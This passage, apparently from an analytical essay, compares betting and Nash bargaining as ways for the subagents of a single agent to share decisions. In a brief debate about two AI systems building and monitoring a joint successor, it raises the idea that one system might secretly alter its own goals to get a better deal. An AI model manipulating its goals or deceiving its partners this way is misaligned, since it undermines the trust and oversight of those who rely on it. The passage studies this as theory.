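A critic replied that efficient merging would still produce a single maximiser of expected utility. If the merged agent's plan weren't Pareto optimal, both parties could agree on a better one, and every Pareto-optimal plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. When their priors differ, this maximiser is the agent in *Servant of Many Masters*, whose prior is a mixture of the parties' priors, each paired with that party's goals.

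Ngo answers that the parties may not trust anyone enough to create such an agent. A married couple who each make some of the decisions will sometimes work against each other. Putting one of them in charge could avoid this, but the other would have no guarantee that their wishes still counted. The critic suggested that two AI systems could build a successor together, watch each other throughout, and then hand over everything they own. Ngo thinks this would work only if they could read the successor's goals in its code, which they couldn't do with an ordinary neural network. Even then, one system might change its own goals beforehand to get a better deal, for instance by making itself furious whenever it doesn't get cake.

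The critic is probably right about parties that can make any binding agreement, and Ngo is probably right about parties that can't check what they are agreeing to. It's hard to say which description fits the parts of a single agent. The parts can't leave, which makes agreements easier to enforce, but they may have no way to inspect each other.

*Well-Founded Arbitration Under Internal Epistemic Pluralities* (Tanwisuth, 2025) proposes a more cautious agent, which doesn't act if reasonable weightings of its parts would lead to noticeably different actions.

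### Betting and bargaining compared

Betting responds more strongly to evidence than bargaining does. If Alice and Bob bet on a series of cakes, the better forecaster soon has nearly all the weight. If they instead bargain again after each cake, they split every one equally, however well each of them forecasts. An equal split may be an advantage when the subagents want different things. But if they want the same thing, the agent would waste what it had learned about who predicts well, unless it weighted their forecasts by their track records.

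Subagents can also bargain over disputes they can't bet on. Ana and Ben had nothing to bet on in their dispute about the medieval lord, but they could still divide the decisions about the plaque and the lessons between them. That deal is the Nash solution when the disagreement point is to make those decisions by coin toss.

A guaranteed minimum protects minority subagents better than a pure bet or a bargain made in advance. An advance bargain ensures only that each subagent expects, by its own beliefs, to do at least as well as its fallback, and those beliefs may be wrong. However, guarantees leave less influence for better predictors. If an agent with 100 subagents guaranteed each of them 1% of its time, it would have no time left to allocate by accuracy. Guaranteeing each of them 0.1% would leave 90%.

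Betting is better than Nash bargaining at getting the parts to reveal their beliefs. A Kelly bettor who thinks rain is 80% likely, but bets as if it were 90% likely, expects about 0.044 less log wealth than if it bet honestly, provided its bets don't move the price. In a Nash bargain, Bob gains by lying about the colour of the cake, and Alice gains by lying about her fallback.

However, betting gives the parts more reason to steer events. Under the pure bet, a part that could change the colour of the cake would gain 30 by changing it. With a guaranteed minimum of 10, it would gain only 15, and if the parts bargained after seeing the cake, it would gain nothing. A part that couldn't change the colour might still threaten the others, so bargaining is safest when no part can do much harm by refusing to cooperate.
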